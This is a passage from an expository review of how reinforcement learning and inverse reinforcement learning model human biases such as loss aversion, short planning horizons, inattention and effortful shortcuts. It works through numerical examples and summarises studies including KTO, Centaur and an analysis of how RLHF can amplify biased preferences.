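The simplest choice is to transform the reward at each step. Chan and colleagues replace a positive reward r with ln(1 + r) and a negative one with −λ × ln(1 + |r|). Values of λ in this formula aren't comparable to those in the table. Under this formula, a person refuses the coin toss if λ is above 1.09, compared with 1.5 under linear value. The threshold also depends on the unit of reward, and rises to 1.32 if rewards are in hundreds of dollars.

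*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) used a linear version, multiplying each drop in a simulated trader's portfolio by λ. Values of 1.5 and 2 brought no consistent benefit, and higher values made returns worse. But the simulated prices followed a random walk, so no strategy could make money on average, and the experiment provides little evidence about loss aversion in a market where skill matters.

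Another approach is to let the reference point move. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, mention past rewards and expectations as candidates. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ratliff and Mazumdar use expectations. They apply the value function to the *surprise* at each step:

surprise = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the level of expectation at which good and bad surprises balance, so that v(surprise) averages zero. For the coin toss with λ = 2.25 and linear value, that level is −23.1. Winning is then a pleasant surprise of 173.1 and losing an unpleasant one of 76.9. The two balance because each unit of unpleasant surprise counts 2.25 times as much.

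The remaining approach is to add up all the rewards and apply prospect theory once, to the total. The table compares the three approaches for λ = 2.25, with linear value and no discounting or probability weighting. In the last column, the person must commit to all three tosses in advance.

| What the person evaluates | Pay $100, then get $150 for certain | One toss for $150 or −$100 | Three tosses |
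|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing distorted | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Reward at each step | −75 | −37.5 | −112.5 |
| Surprise at each step | 50 | −23.1 | −69.2 |
| Total at the end | 50 | −37.5 | 4.7 |

A person who evaluates each reward separately turns down a guaranteed profit, because the payment hurts more than the later receipt pleases. A person who evaluates surprises accepts it, because nothing unexpected happens. Only the person who looks at the total refuses one toss but accepts three, because the chance of ending up behind is the same but the average winnings are larger relative to the likely losses. In 1995 the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler used the same reasoning to explain why investors who frequently check their shares find them unattractive.

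### Why distorting the total breaks the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation depends on each state having a single value, however the person got there. That fails when the person evaluates the total. Suppose someone has made two tosses and can choose whether to make a third:

- With $300 already won, the third toss leads to $450 or $200. It scores 325, against 300 for stopping, so the person plays.
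- With $50 won, it leads to $200 or −$50. It scores 43.75, against 50 for stopping, so the person stops.
- With $200 lost, it leads to −$50 or −$300. It scores −393.75, against −450 for stopping, so the person plays.

The coin and the stakes are identical each time. A modeller can fix the equation by adding the running total to the state, but this makes the problem much larger, and it isn't enough if the person also distorts probabilities.

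Suppose a prize requires two heads in a row. The chance at the start is 25%, which gets a weight of 0.29 with the 1992 parameters. The Bellman equation would work backwards one toss at a time, weighting each 50% chance as 0.42, and get 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.18. The results differ because the weight on an outcome depends on its overall probability from the start. After the first head, the person sees the remaining chance differently and may want to change plans, like the present-biased person with a gym membership.

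Learning algorithms can avoid the Bellman equation by adjusting the policy directly. Lepel and Barakat (2024) developed one that runs many complete episodes, applies prospect theory to each episode's total reward and makes the actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. Velez (2026), in *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk*, tested it on a small grid where the wind can blow an agent off a cliff. The penalty was 1 for each step and 30 for a fall.

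An ordinary learning agent took a path at a moderate distance from the edge in 57% of trials. An agent with distorted probabilities took the safest path in 58% of trials when λ = 1 and in 79% when λ = 2.25. Velez attributes this increase to loss aversion. This explanation is doubtful if the reference point was zero, because every outcome on this grid would then be a loss, and raising λ would multiply all the scores by the same amount without changing their order. The increase may instead come from how the algorithm responds to larger numbers.

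Another of Velez's grids gives better evidence that the reference point matters. Reaching the goal earned 100 and falling earned 3, and the ordinary agent always took the safe path. When Velez set the reference point close to the best result available on the risky path, the safe path counted as a loss, and the agent took the risky path 28% of the time.

### A bias that looks like a preference

If loss aversion transforms the reward at each step, a loss-averse person with reward r behaves exactly like an unbiased person with the transformed reward. Chan and colleagues note that solving their altered Bellman equation is the same as solving the ordinary one with the transformed reward. The two people therefore make the same choices in every environment, and if both are Boltzmann-rational, they make the same mistakes equally often.

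If someone gives a $100 loss 2.25 times the weight of a $100 gain, a program observing their choices can't determine whether this is a bias or what they really want. A program managing their savings still has to decide whether to turn down bets that are profitable on average but that they would refuse. Experimenters can estimate this ratio, λ, only because they know the sums of money and assume that an unbiased person would weigh gains and losses equally.

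The winter driver is an even harder case, because all the rewards in that example are costs. With linear value, λ = 2.25 changes the value of covering the windscreen from −3 to −6.75 and the value of leaving it bare from −4 to −9. Covering it is still the better action, but loss aversion makes the driver look more careful. At β = 1 the driver now covers it on 90% of nights instead of 73%, exactly as an unbiased driver with β = 2.25 would.

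Loss aversion can affect choices even when every reward is negative, if people react to surprises. Suppose frost comes one night in four. An unbiased driver leaves the glass bare, because the expected reward is −2, compared with −3 for covering it. A driver who multiplies every loss by 2.25 also leaves it bare. But a driver who gives bad surprises 2.25 times the weight of good ones values bare glass at −3.43 and covers it. Caution alone is still weak evidence of bias, because it can be the best policy for an unbiased person when a loss would be disastrous, as a later section explains.

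### Inferring attitudes to risk

Ratliff and Mazumdar try to infer how people treat risk from their actions, assuming that the learner already knows the reward function. The learner has to estimate four parameters, the steepness and curvature of the value function for gains and for losses. It starts with a guess, computes the action values and converts them into Boltzmann probabilities with β fixed at 4. It then calculates the likelihood of the recorded actions and adjusts the guess to increase it.

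The usual value function becomes infinitely steep at the reference point when α is below 1, so the learner can't reliably compute which way to adjust its estimate. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore also tried a slightly altered function without this problem.

They tested both only on simulated agents. The agents moved around a grid of small gains and losses, and 7% of their moves went in the wrong direction. From 1,000 recorded walks for each type of agent, the learner recovered policies whose probabilities were, on average, within 5 percentage points of the true ones. With the altered curve, the average gap was 1.0 to 1.3 points. The learner did about as well when it used the altered curve for an agent that had the original one.

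These results concern how well the learner reproduces behaviour. Different combinations of steepness and curvature can produce similar policies, so a close match doesn't guarantee that the learner has found the right λ. The learner also knows the reward in advance, which removes the main difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning.

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues had addressed more of that difficulty in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017). They used data from people playing a simulated driving game to infer both how bad people consider different outcomes and their attitude to risk. Their model allows any attitude from considering only the average outcome to considering only the worst. It captured driving styles from risk-neutral to very cautious, and fitted the players better than a model that left out risk.

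However, their model has no reference point, and adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option it predicts people will choose. It therefore could not reproduce the answers of Tversky and Kahneman's students, who became much less cautious once an extra $70 had turned every loss into a gain. The model can describe a careful driver, but it can't show whether the care comes from loss aversion.

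### Prospect theory in robots and language models

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a prospect theory model for predicting what their human partners will do. Their example is a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but under the theory's 1992 parameters its subjective value is only about 77% of the sure payment's.

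A Boltzmann-rational model predicts that more than half of people will take the gamble. In experiments on driving and on stacking cups with a robot arm, Kwon and colleagues found that prospect theory predicted people's choices better. Robots that used it also worked with people more safely and efficiently.

Prospect theory can also make simulated people more realistic. In *Limited or Biased*, Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) trained artificial investors with rewards based on prospect theory and distorted beliefs. The investors became cautious about gains and took risks to avoid losses. In the simulated market, they made shares easier to trade but moved prices further from the shares' underlying value.

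Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies prospect theory to training language models. It needs only a label marking a single answer as good or bad, whereas earlier methods usually needed people to compare two answers to the same question. KTO measures how much more likely the model has become to give an answer since training began, and compares this with a reference point, the average change across answers. An S-shaped curve, which flattens for large gains and losses, then determines how strongly to reinforce or discourage the answer.

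Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat comparison-based methods on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. KTO is less closely tied to human loss aversion than its name suggests. Its default settings give good and bad answers equal weight, and it leaves out probability weighting. It also doesn't estimate anyone's λ or correct the labels for bias. In *Humanline* (2025), Ethayarajh and others argued that common reinforcement learning methods already have an effect similar to probability weighting, because they include a step that limits how far each update can change a model.

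## Limited foresight, limited attention and false beliefs

A driver with sound aims may still leave the windscreen uncovered overnight because they think frost is unlikely, overlook it, or don't plan as far ahead as the morning. Their rewards and discounting can be those of an ideal chooser, while the error lies in their model of the world or in how much they plan. Most people would probably want an assistant to correct such errors.

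### Optimism and the illusion of control

In the Bellman equation, a person's picture of the world is a set of transition probabilities. Chan and colleagues distort these in two ways. People often overestimate their ability to control random events, and to model this *illusion of control*, Chan and colleagues raise each probability to a power n and rescale the results to add up to 1:

P_n(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)^n / Σ P(s″ | s, a)^n

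At n = 1 the person's beliefs are correct. As n grows, the person becomes more confident in the most likely outcome and eventually acts as if nothing were random. As n falls towards 0, every possible outcome seems equally likely to them.

Suppose frost comes on two nights in five. Leaving the glass bare is then worth 0.8 × 0.4 × −10 = −3.2, so covering it, at −3, is slightly better. A driver with n = 2 puts the chance of frost at 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31, values bare glass at −2.46 and leaves it uncovered. Where frost comes on three nights in five, the same driver puts the chance at 0.69 and worries too much. At even odds, n has no effect. The formula therefore describes overconfidence in whichever outcome is more likely, good or bad, which is not quite the same as believing that one can influence the outcome.

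The formula for *optimism* does depend on whether an outcome is good or bad:

P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × (R + γ × V(s′)))

R is the reward for the step and V(s′) is the value of the state it leads to. A positive ω makes good outcomes seem more likely, and a negative ω does the same for bad ones. For example, a driver faces an even chance of frost, where a frozen morning contributes 0.8 × −10 = −8 and a clear one contributes 0. With ω = 0.1, the driver puts the chance of frost at 0.31 and leaves the glass uncovered, whereas with ω = −0.1 they put it at 0.69.

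An optimist's beliefs therefore depend on what they want. A driver with the same ω who minds scraping less, at −6, puts the chance of frost at 0.38. A learner can't measure an optimist's beliefs in one situation and reuse them where the stakes differ.

### Inferring what a person believes

Most IRL algorithms infer a person's rewards and assume that the person's beliefs about the world are correct. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead recorded behaviour on tasks whose rewards they already knew, and inferred the transitions that people seemed to expect.

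Their learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational person whose Bellman equation uses the transitions the person believes in rather than the real ones. It fits separate action values for each task but one set of beliefs across all tasks. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions, with a penalty wherever the action values and beliefs violate the Bellman equation.

Many different beliefs can explain the same actions. If a driver who makes no random errors leaves the glass bare, the learner can infer only that the driver put the chance of frost below 0.375, where both options are worth −3. A single task can reveal even less. If someone always walks to the same door, the learner can explain every step by supposing that they expect any step to lead straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals. In some experiments they also assumed that people expect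 only outcomes that some action could really produce, so a person might confuse left with right but would not expect to jump across the room.

The first test of the idea used a grid world and simulated people with badly mistaken beliefs. Standard IRL inferred the wrong rewards. A learner that first inferred the beliefs from tasks with known rewards then inferred accurate rewards on new tasks. A learner that tried to infer rewards and beliefs together beat random guessing but did much worse than the two-stage method.

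Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and their play was best explained by assuming they believed the game was slower than it was. Reddy and colleagues used these inferred beliefs to help the players. At each key press, a program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without.

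Reddy and colleagues say the improvement gives them confidence that the inferred beliefs are accurate, but slow reactions could also explain it. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone who reacts slowly. A player who knows exactly how fast the craft falls but presses the keys late might also leave a similar record to one who misjudges its speed. Reddy and colleagues themselves point out that people may know the real rules but plan with a simpler version because they lack the computing power to plan with the real ones.

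### Leaving things out

One way to simplify a situation is to ignore parts of it. Someone overtaking on a motorway needs to think about the car in front and the car in the passing lane, but not about one parked at the roadside. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tried to infer from people's driving what they tend to overlook. They built on a 2022 theory by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which a person selects a set of objects C and then plans as if nothing else existed. In the extended version, each set has a score:

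score(C) = V(C) − number of objects in C + Σ bias weight × number of objects of that kind in C

V(C) is the reward that the person's plan actually earns, including the effect of any collisions with objects they left out. Each object in the set takes up one point of attention. The bias weights represent habits, such as a southern Californian's habit of not watching for ice. The person chooses a set with probability proportional to exp(score).

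If the bias weight for ice is −10, noticing a patch of ice is worthwhile only if it improves the outcome by more than 11 points. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver with this weight on a small road where hitting a parked car cost 100 points and ice made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The driver crossed one icy patch and avoided another. With a weight of −100, the driver crossed both and risked hitting the parked cars.

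To test the inference, they simulated 1,000 drivers with random bias weights, recorded 125 trips by each, and searched for the weights that made those trips most probable. The learner recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but the weights for parked cars poorly. Overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that nearly all the drivers paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias weights, so their behaviour gave little information about those weights.

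Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could reproduce the simulated driver's behaviour without a model of attention. They gave it the true rewards and let it adjust the discount factor, the noise, and two added bonuses, one for driving on ice and one for ice between cones. The best-fitting policy was still noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided one of two icy patches that the driver had crossed about equally often.

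A driver who overlooks ice treats it as ordinary road, whereas one who enjoys ice seeks it out, so the reward bonus for ice is a poor substitute for inattention. By contrast, changing the reward function reproduced loss aversion at each step exactly. A more flexible reward function might have fitted these trips better too, but it would be less likely to carry over to another road.

A more realistic test used ten traffic scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving car company Waymo. It simulated 215 drivers who each attended to one other vehicle, with biases that depended on how the vehicles were moving. The learner reliably recovered the biases from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

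These tests show that the method works when people behave as the theory predicts. It inferred biases only for simulated drivers that followed the theory, chose what to attend to once per trip, and had rewards that the learner knew. Banerjee and colleagues say that validating the method on human behaviour is an important next step.

### Why a short horizon is not heavy discounting

Someone can also know a situation completely and accurately but fail to think it through. Chan and colleagues model this by running only h steps of the Bellman equation, so the modelled person weighs all rewards within the next h steps equally and ignores later ones.

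No discount factor has the same effect as a short planning horizon. Suppose someone counts only rewards that arrive now, in one step or in two steps. They would choose 2 points in two steps over 1 point now. An exponential discounter with discount factor γ makes that choice only if 2 × γ² is more than 1, which requires γ above about 0.71. The short-sighted planner would also choose 1 point now over 100 points in three steps, because they don't count rewards that far ahead. An exponential discounter does that only if 100 × γ³ is less than 1, which requires γ below about 0.22.

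*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result from the fact that exponential weights shrink but never reach zero, whereas a cut-off sets every weight from step h onwards to zero.

The distinction matters to an assistant. Telling an impatient person about the 100 points won't change their mind, because they already knew and didn't want to wait. Someone with a short horizon would probably be grateful to be told.

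How far people look ahead also varies with the situation. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people planned fewer steps ahead under time pressure, and others in which they stopped exploring a line of action once it led to a large loss. Stopping at a loss could easily be mistaken for loss aversion, because someone who never looks past the loss will miss a larger gain that follows it. In the Google Maps work mentioned earlier, a model with a ten-step planning horizon predicted routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon.

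### State-Conditional AIRL

Kim and colleagues' method, State-Conditional AIRL, infers both a reward function and a planning depth that can change from moment to moment. It extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy and a *discriminator* against each other. The discriminator learns to tell a person's actions from the policy's, and learns a reward function in the process. The policy learns to earn that reward, which makes its actions harder to tell from the person's.

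Training has two stages. In the first, four policies share one reward function. Each policy adds up rewards over its own number of steps, h, and relies on a *critic*, a network that estimates future value, for everything after that. In the second stage, the policies stay fixed while a *router* learns a probability for each depth in each state. The final policy mixes the four:

P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) × P_h(a | s)

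The router's training adjusts p(h | s) to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible.

Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant in two computer tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a simulated road on foot, and the policies had depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway, and the depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's, on road layouts and traffic scenarios not in the training data.

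| Model | Pedestrian crossing | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the commonest action | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Standard AIRL, unlimited horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| State-Conditional AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

State-Conditional AIRL improved on standard AIRL by about 10 percentage points in the pedestrian task and 9 on the highway. In the pedestrian task, a single fixed depth provided more than half of the gain. Letting the depth change within an episode added 3 points in that task and 4 on the highway.

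Behavioural cloning, which assumes nothing about planning, was more accurate in both tasks. On the highway, always predicting that the participant would do nothing was also more accurate, because participants did nothing 79% of the time. Some of the router's advantage may also have little to do with depth, because Kim and colleagues fitted it directly to people's actions, and mixing any four sufficiently different policies could probably improve the fit.

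Inverse reinforcement learning is used mainly to infer rewards rather than to predict behaviour, and there is no sign yet that modelling depth improves the inferred rewards. The rewards from State-Conditional AIRL correlated with those from standard AIRL at about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway, not far below the agreement between two runs of State-Conditional AIRL (0.80 and 0.87). Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, and Kim and colleagues do not claim to have recovered them.

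It is also doubtful that h measures how far a person looks ahead. The critic estimates everything after step h, so even the shallowest policy takes the distant future into account. Kim and colleagues note that with perfect critics, the depth would not change the training signal on average. The depth h controls how much of that signal comes from rewards along the way and how much from the critic's estimates.

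### Depth, anxiety and impulsivity

Kim and colleagues then compared the inferred depths with questionnaire scores. In the pedestrian task, people whose depth varied less from state to state reported more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.033). After controlling for task performance, the correlation was −0.23 and no longer significant (p = 0.108).

The correlation also depends on how long the router trains. It was −0.08 when training stopped once predictions on fresh data no longer improved, and −0.34 after 10,000 steps, when those predictions had become much worse. Kim and colleagues also simulated agents whose mix of depths was the same in every state, and still got a correlation of −0.24. The result may therefore reflect which depths a person uses overall rather than how they adapt to the situation.

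Impulsivity was correlated with how much the depth changed when a vehicle was near. With task performance controlled, the correlation was −0.25 among pedestrians (p = 0.080) and +0.42 on the highway (p = 0.003). Kim and colleagues attribute the opposite signs to impulsive people shifting further in the usual direction, which was towards shallower policies near cars on foot and deeper ones on the highway. That is possible, but the highway measure is unstable. When they retrained the model on the same data, the new ranking of participants correlated with the old one at only about 0.2.

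These correlations are a reason to run an experiment that changes people's foresight directly, for example through time pressure, as Kim and colleagues suggest. The correlations are too fragile to support judgements about individuals, and Kim and colleagues say that the inferred depth is not a diagnostic measure.

### Inferring how much people think

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) measures planning by the amount of computation a person does before acting. It starts from a weakness of the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action depends on its value but not on how hard that value is to work out. Someone in a maze who prefers the orange exit may still head for the blue one if the path to the orange exit is just as short but harder to find. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts the same choice however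 hard the path is to find.

Their alternative gives each person, or group of people, a probability distribution over budgets m:

P(a | s) = Σ P(m | person) × P(a | s, R, m)

The last term is the probability that a search procedure picks action a after m rounds of computation. Running the search separately for each value of m would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer round by round and can stop at any point. A single run of 20 rounds also produces the answers for every smaller m.

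This model predicted 44% of the moves of simulated agents in mazes with five exits, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. The test favoured the model because the agents used the same search procedure. Even so, the model made errors, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to wrongly inferred rewards, so a learner can estimate someone's budget correctly and still infer the wrong rewards.

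The gains were small on data from real people. In one game, a speaker described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out, and the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the partner would understand the description. On data from 948 games, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time with a separate budget distribution for each skill level, compared with 83.9% for a model with Boltzmann noise. With a separate distribution for each level of difficulty, it was slightly less accurate than the Boltzmann model, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, it predicted 44.17% of moves correctly, compared with 43.77% for an earlier method that adjusts how the search explores and 42.06% for plain imitation.

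The inferred budgets are more informative than these scores. The weakest speakers seemed to describe colours literally, while better ones sometimes took their partner's point of view. Chess players had larger budgets if they were stronger or had more time per move. Budgets also rose with the opponent's strength, though this may just reflect the players' own strength, since chess players usually face opponents near their own level. The Boltzmann policy distribution, covered in a later section, allows for systematic error without the modeller having to specify a limit of this kind.

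### Shortcuts that make sense

Chess players who search further when they have more time are using a limited resource sensibly. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply this idea to thinking in general. They judge a way of thinking by the expected reward of the actions it leads to, minus a penalty for the time and effort it takes.

The best method by this standard can still produce systematic errors. People who estimate a quantity by starting from an arbitrary number and adjusting it tend to stop too close to that number, a bias called *anchoring*. If each adjustment takes as much effort as the last but improves the estimate less, it eventually makes sense to stop, even though the estimate is still biased.

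The driver faces a similar trade-off over whether to check the weather forecast. Suppose the forecast is always right. Where frost comes every other night, a driver who checks covers the glass only when necessary, at an average cost of 1.5, while a driver who doesn't check covers it every night at a cost of 3, so checking saves 1.5. In the milder town, where frost comes one night in ten, the average cost is 0.3 with the forecast and 0.8 without it, so checking saves only 0.5. If the effort of checking costs 1, the driver should check in the cold town but not in the mild one.

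A learner that observed this driver in the cold town might infer that they always know when frost is coming. In the mild town it would observe them leaving the glass bare on frosty nights, and might infer that they had become careless or no longer minded scraping. It could have predicted the behaviour in both towns if it had inferred how much effort checking takes the driver. So where Lieder and Griffiths are right, a learner should try to infer the effort that a person takes shortcuts to avoid, because the shortcuts will change with the situation.

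An assistant that can check the forecast without effort should do so in both towns, whatever the driver would have done alone. It should copy the driver's aims but not a shortcut the driver takes only to save effort. But effort is still a burden on the driver, so an assistant that kept interrupting them with questions could easily do more harm than good.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a shortcut can be more accurate than a full analysis, whereas Lieder and Griffiths treat it as a compromise between accuracy and effort. In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and colleagues describe a rule called *take-the-best*, which people might use to guess which of two cities is larger. Someone using the rule checks the clues in order of reliability, chooses based on the first one that distinguishes the cities, and ignores the rest. In tests on 20 prediction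 problems, the rule was more accurate on new cases than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. With little data, a complicated method tends to learn accidental patterns that don't recur.

Gigerenzer calls a rule *ecologically rational* if it suits the environment where people use it. He argues that many supposed biases come from judging people by the wrong standard.

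People can use either view to justify too much behaviour as rational. A modeller who is free to choose how heavily to penalise thinking can make almost any behaviour look optimal, and a rule that suits one environment may fail badly in another. Neither view helps someone whose shortcut has stopped working, such as a driver who keeps mild-weather habits in a cold town.

Gigerenzer's argument is still a reason for caution when building a learner that corrects human errors, because the learner measures those errors against its own model of the world, which may be worse than the person's. If the local forecast is often wrong, a driver who ignores it and goes by the time of year may be choosing better, but a learner that relies on the forecast would record this as a bias.

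## How a learned policy comes to share human biases

A driver who keeps mild-weather habits in a cold town can pass them on to any program that learns from a log of what the driver does each evening. A policy trained by behavioural cloning copies the habits. A program that infers rewards may decide that the driver hardly minds scraping ice, and then act on that in towns where the driver has never lived. A policy can also show a bias that none of the people in its training data had.

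### Cloning copies the frequencies

Behavioural cloning usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P(a | s) over the recorded choices. Suppose a driver leaves the glass bare on a fraction f of evenings, and the policy gives that action probability p. The loss is then:

−f × log p − (1 − f) × log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = f, so with enough data and a flexible enough policy, the clone leaves the glass bare exactly as often as the driver did, whether or not that was a good choice.

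The present-biased driver with b = 0.7 values covering the glass at −3 and leaving it bare at −2.8, so at β = 1 this driver leaves it bare on 55% of nights. The clone's estimate of this rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points after 100 nights of data and 0.5 points after 10,000. More data therefore makes the clone a more accurate copy of a biased driver.

Engineers often make a trained policy always take its most probable action, which removes the noise. The table shows the effect on three drivers. Each night is scored by the unbiased values, −3 for covering the glass and −4 for leaving it bare.

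| Driver, at β = 1 | Bare nights, exact clone | Average value | Bare nights, most probable action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 27% | −3.27 | 0% | −3 |
| Present-biased, b = 0.8 | 45% | −3.45 | 0% | −3 |
| Present-biased, b = 0.7 | 55% | −3.55 | 100% | −4 |

For the first two drivers, the policy does better than the person it learned from. For the third, a bias that only slightly favoured the worse choice becomes a fixed rule, so the policy does worse than the driver.

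### A reversal that nobody in the data has

Training data usually come from many people. Suppose 60% of them discount exponentially by a factor of 0.5 per day and the other 40% by 0.999, and all are Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1 per dollar. Each person chooses between $100 now and $110 a day later. The impatient people value the options at $100 and $55 and take the $100 with probability 0.99. The patient people value them at $100 and $109.89 and take the $100 with probability 0.27. The expected share of people who take the $100 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.70.

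| Days until the $100 | Impatient people choosing $100 | Patient people choosing $100 | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

A clone that takes its most probable action chooses the $100 when it is immediate and the $110 when both payments are at least three days away. A hyperbolic discounter reverses preference in the same way, but everyone in the data has consistent preferences. The impatient people always value the $100 more, but a payment a month away is worth almost nothing to them, so they choose between two such payments at random. The patient minority then makes the $110 the more common choice.

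This version of the effect depends on noise, because the pooled share would stay at 60% for every delay if everyone always chose the option they valued more. Averaging people's values instead of their choices produces a reversal even without noise. The group's average value is 100 for $100 now and 77 for $110 tomorrow, but 38.8 for $100 in thirty days and 42.7 for $110 in thirty-one days. A program that tried to maximise this average would plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 once it was available.

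A policy can partly undo the pooling if its input includes the same person's earlier choices. Someone who has just chosen $100 today is impatient with probability 0.85, so the policy should raise its predicted probability that they will choose it again from 0.70 to 0.88.

### Centaur, a clone of 60,000 people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used cloning to train a model they named Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They computed the loss only on the words that recorded a participant's choice.

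For participants held back from training, Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 64% to the choice the person actually made. Llama without the extra training assigned 56%, and specialised psychological models, including one based on prospect theory, assigned 57%. Part of Centaur's advantage may come from handling pooled data better. Its input includes everything the participant has done so far in the session, whereas each specialised model used a single set of parameters for everyone.

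Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make a series of choices by itself. In one task, some people plan ahead, some repeat choices that were rewarded last time, and others mix the two. Centaur's runs showed a similar spread of strategies, so it had learned more than how an average person acts.

However, predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which one of two options gives a reward more often, until the odds swap halfway through. A rule that repeats the player's previous choice predicts most moves correctly, because players seldom switch. But if the rule plays the game itself, it never switches, even after the odds swap.

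When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this game, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but adapted more. The comparison data for this game came from a simple simulated learner, so the test provides little direct evidence about people. They compared Centaur with human players in a second game. People explore more in this game when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had used the same game and found that Centaur's winnings and exploration resembled people's, so the conclusion depends on which aspect of behaviour one measures.

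A clone can lack some human tendencies and have some that people don't, such as getting stuck on one option. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A clone can reproduce a bias without its cause, but it is then less likely to adapt as a person would when conditions change. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues for examining the training data carefully before interpreting such a model's performance.

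### Reward learning turns a bias into a goal

A program that infers rewards can spread a bias further than a clone does. Suppose it observes the driver who leaves the glass bare on 55% of nights, and models that driver as unbiased and Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.8. If it is given the reward for fitting the cover, −3, it infers that leaving the glass bare is worth −2.8 instead of −4, and therefore that the reward for scraping is −7 instead of −10. It will then leave the glass bare in any town where the chance of frost is below 54%, although the driver's true rewards justify that only below 37.5%.

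Developers of language models use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the answers in a way that explains those choices, assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational.

The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers. If a bias leads three people in four to prefer the worse answer, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring that answer ln 3 / β higher, or 1.10 at β = 1. The language model can therefore score higher by always giving the worse answer.

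How strongly the trained model favours the worse answer depends on the penalty that developers usually add for moving away from the original model. If the original model gives the two answers equally often, a penalty weight of 1 leads the trained model to give the worse answer 75% of the time, the same rate as the people. Lowering the weight to 0.25 raises the odds of the worse answer from 3:1 to 3⁴:1, or 81:1, so the model gives it about 99% of the time.

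Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this on questions covering 29 cognitive biases. They paired unbiased answers with biased ones and created artificial labels instead of using human annotators. Before training, the language model Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did so after training on different mixtures of labels.

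| Labels favouring the biased answer | Unbiased answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% |

Evenly split labels cancelled out and left the model close to where it began. A three-to-one majority of biased labels nearly eliminated the unbiased answers, so a larger majority could hardly make things worse. Horter and colleagues also tried fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 with the three-to-one labels and got almost the same result each time. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts this, because changing β only rescales the scores. Giving less weight to comparisons that look biased did help, as a later section explains.

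### Recommender systems and impulsive clicks

Recommender systems learn mostly from what people click and how long they stay, and much of that behaviour is impulsive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a recommender to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest may hope the host will take it away.

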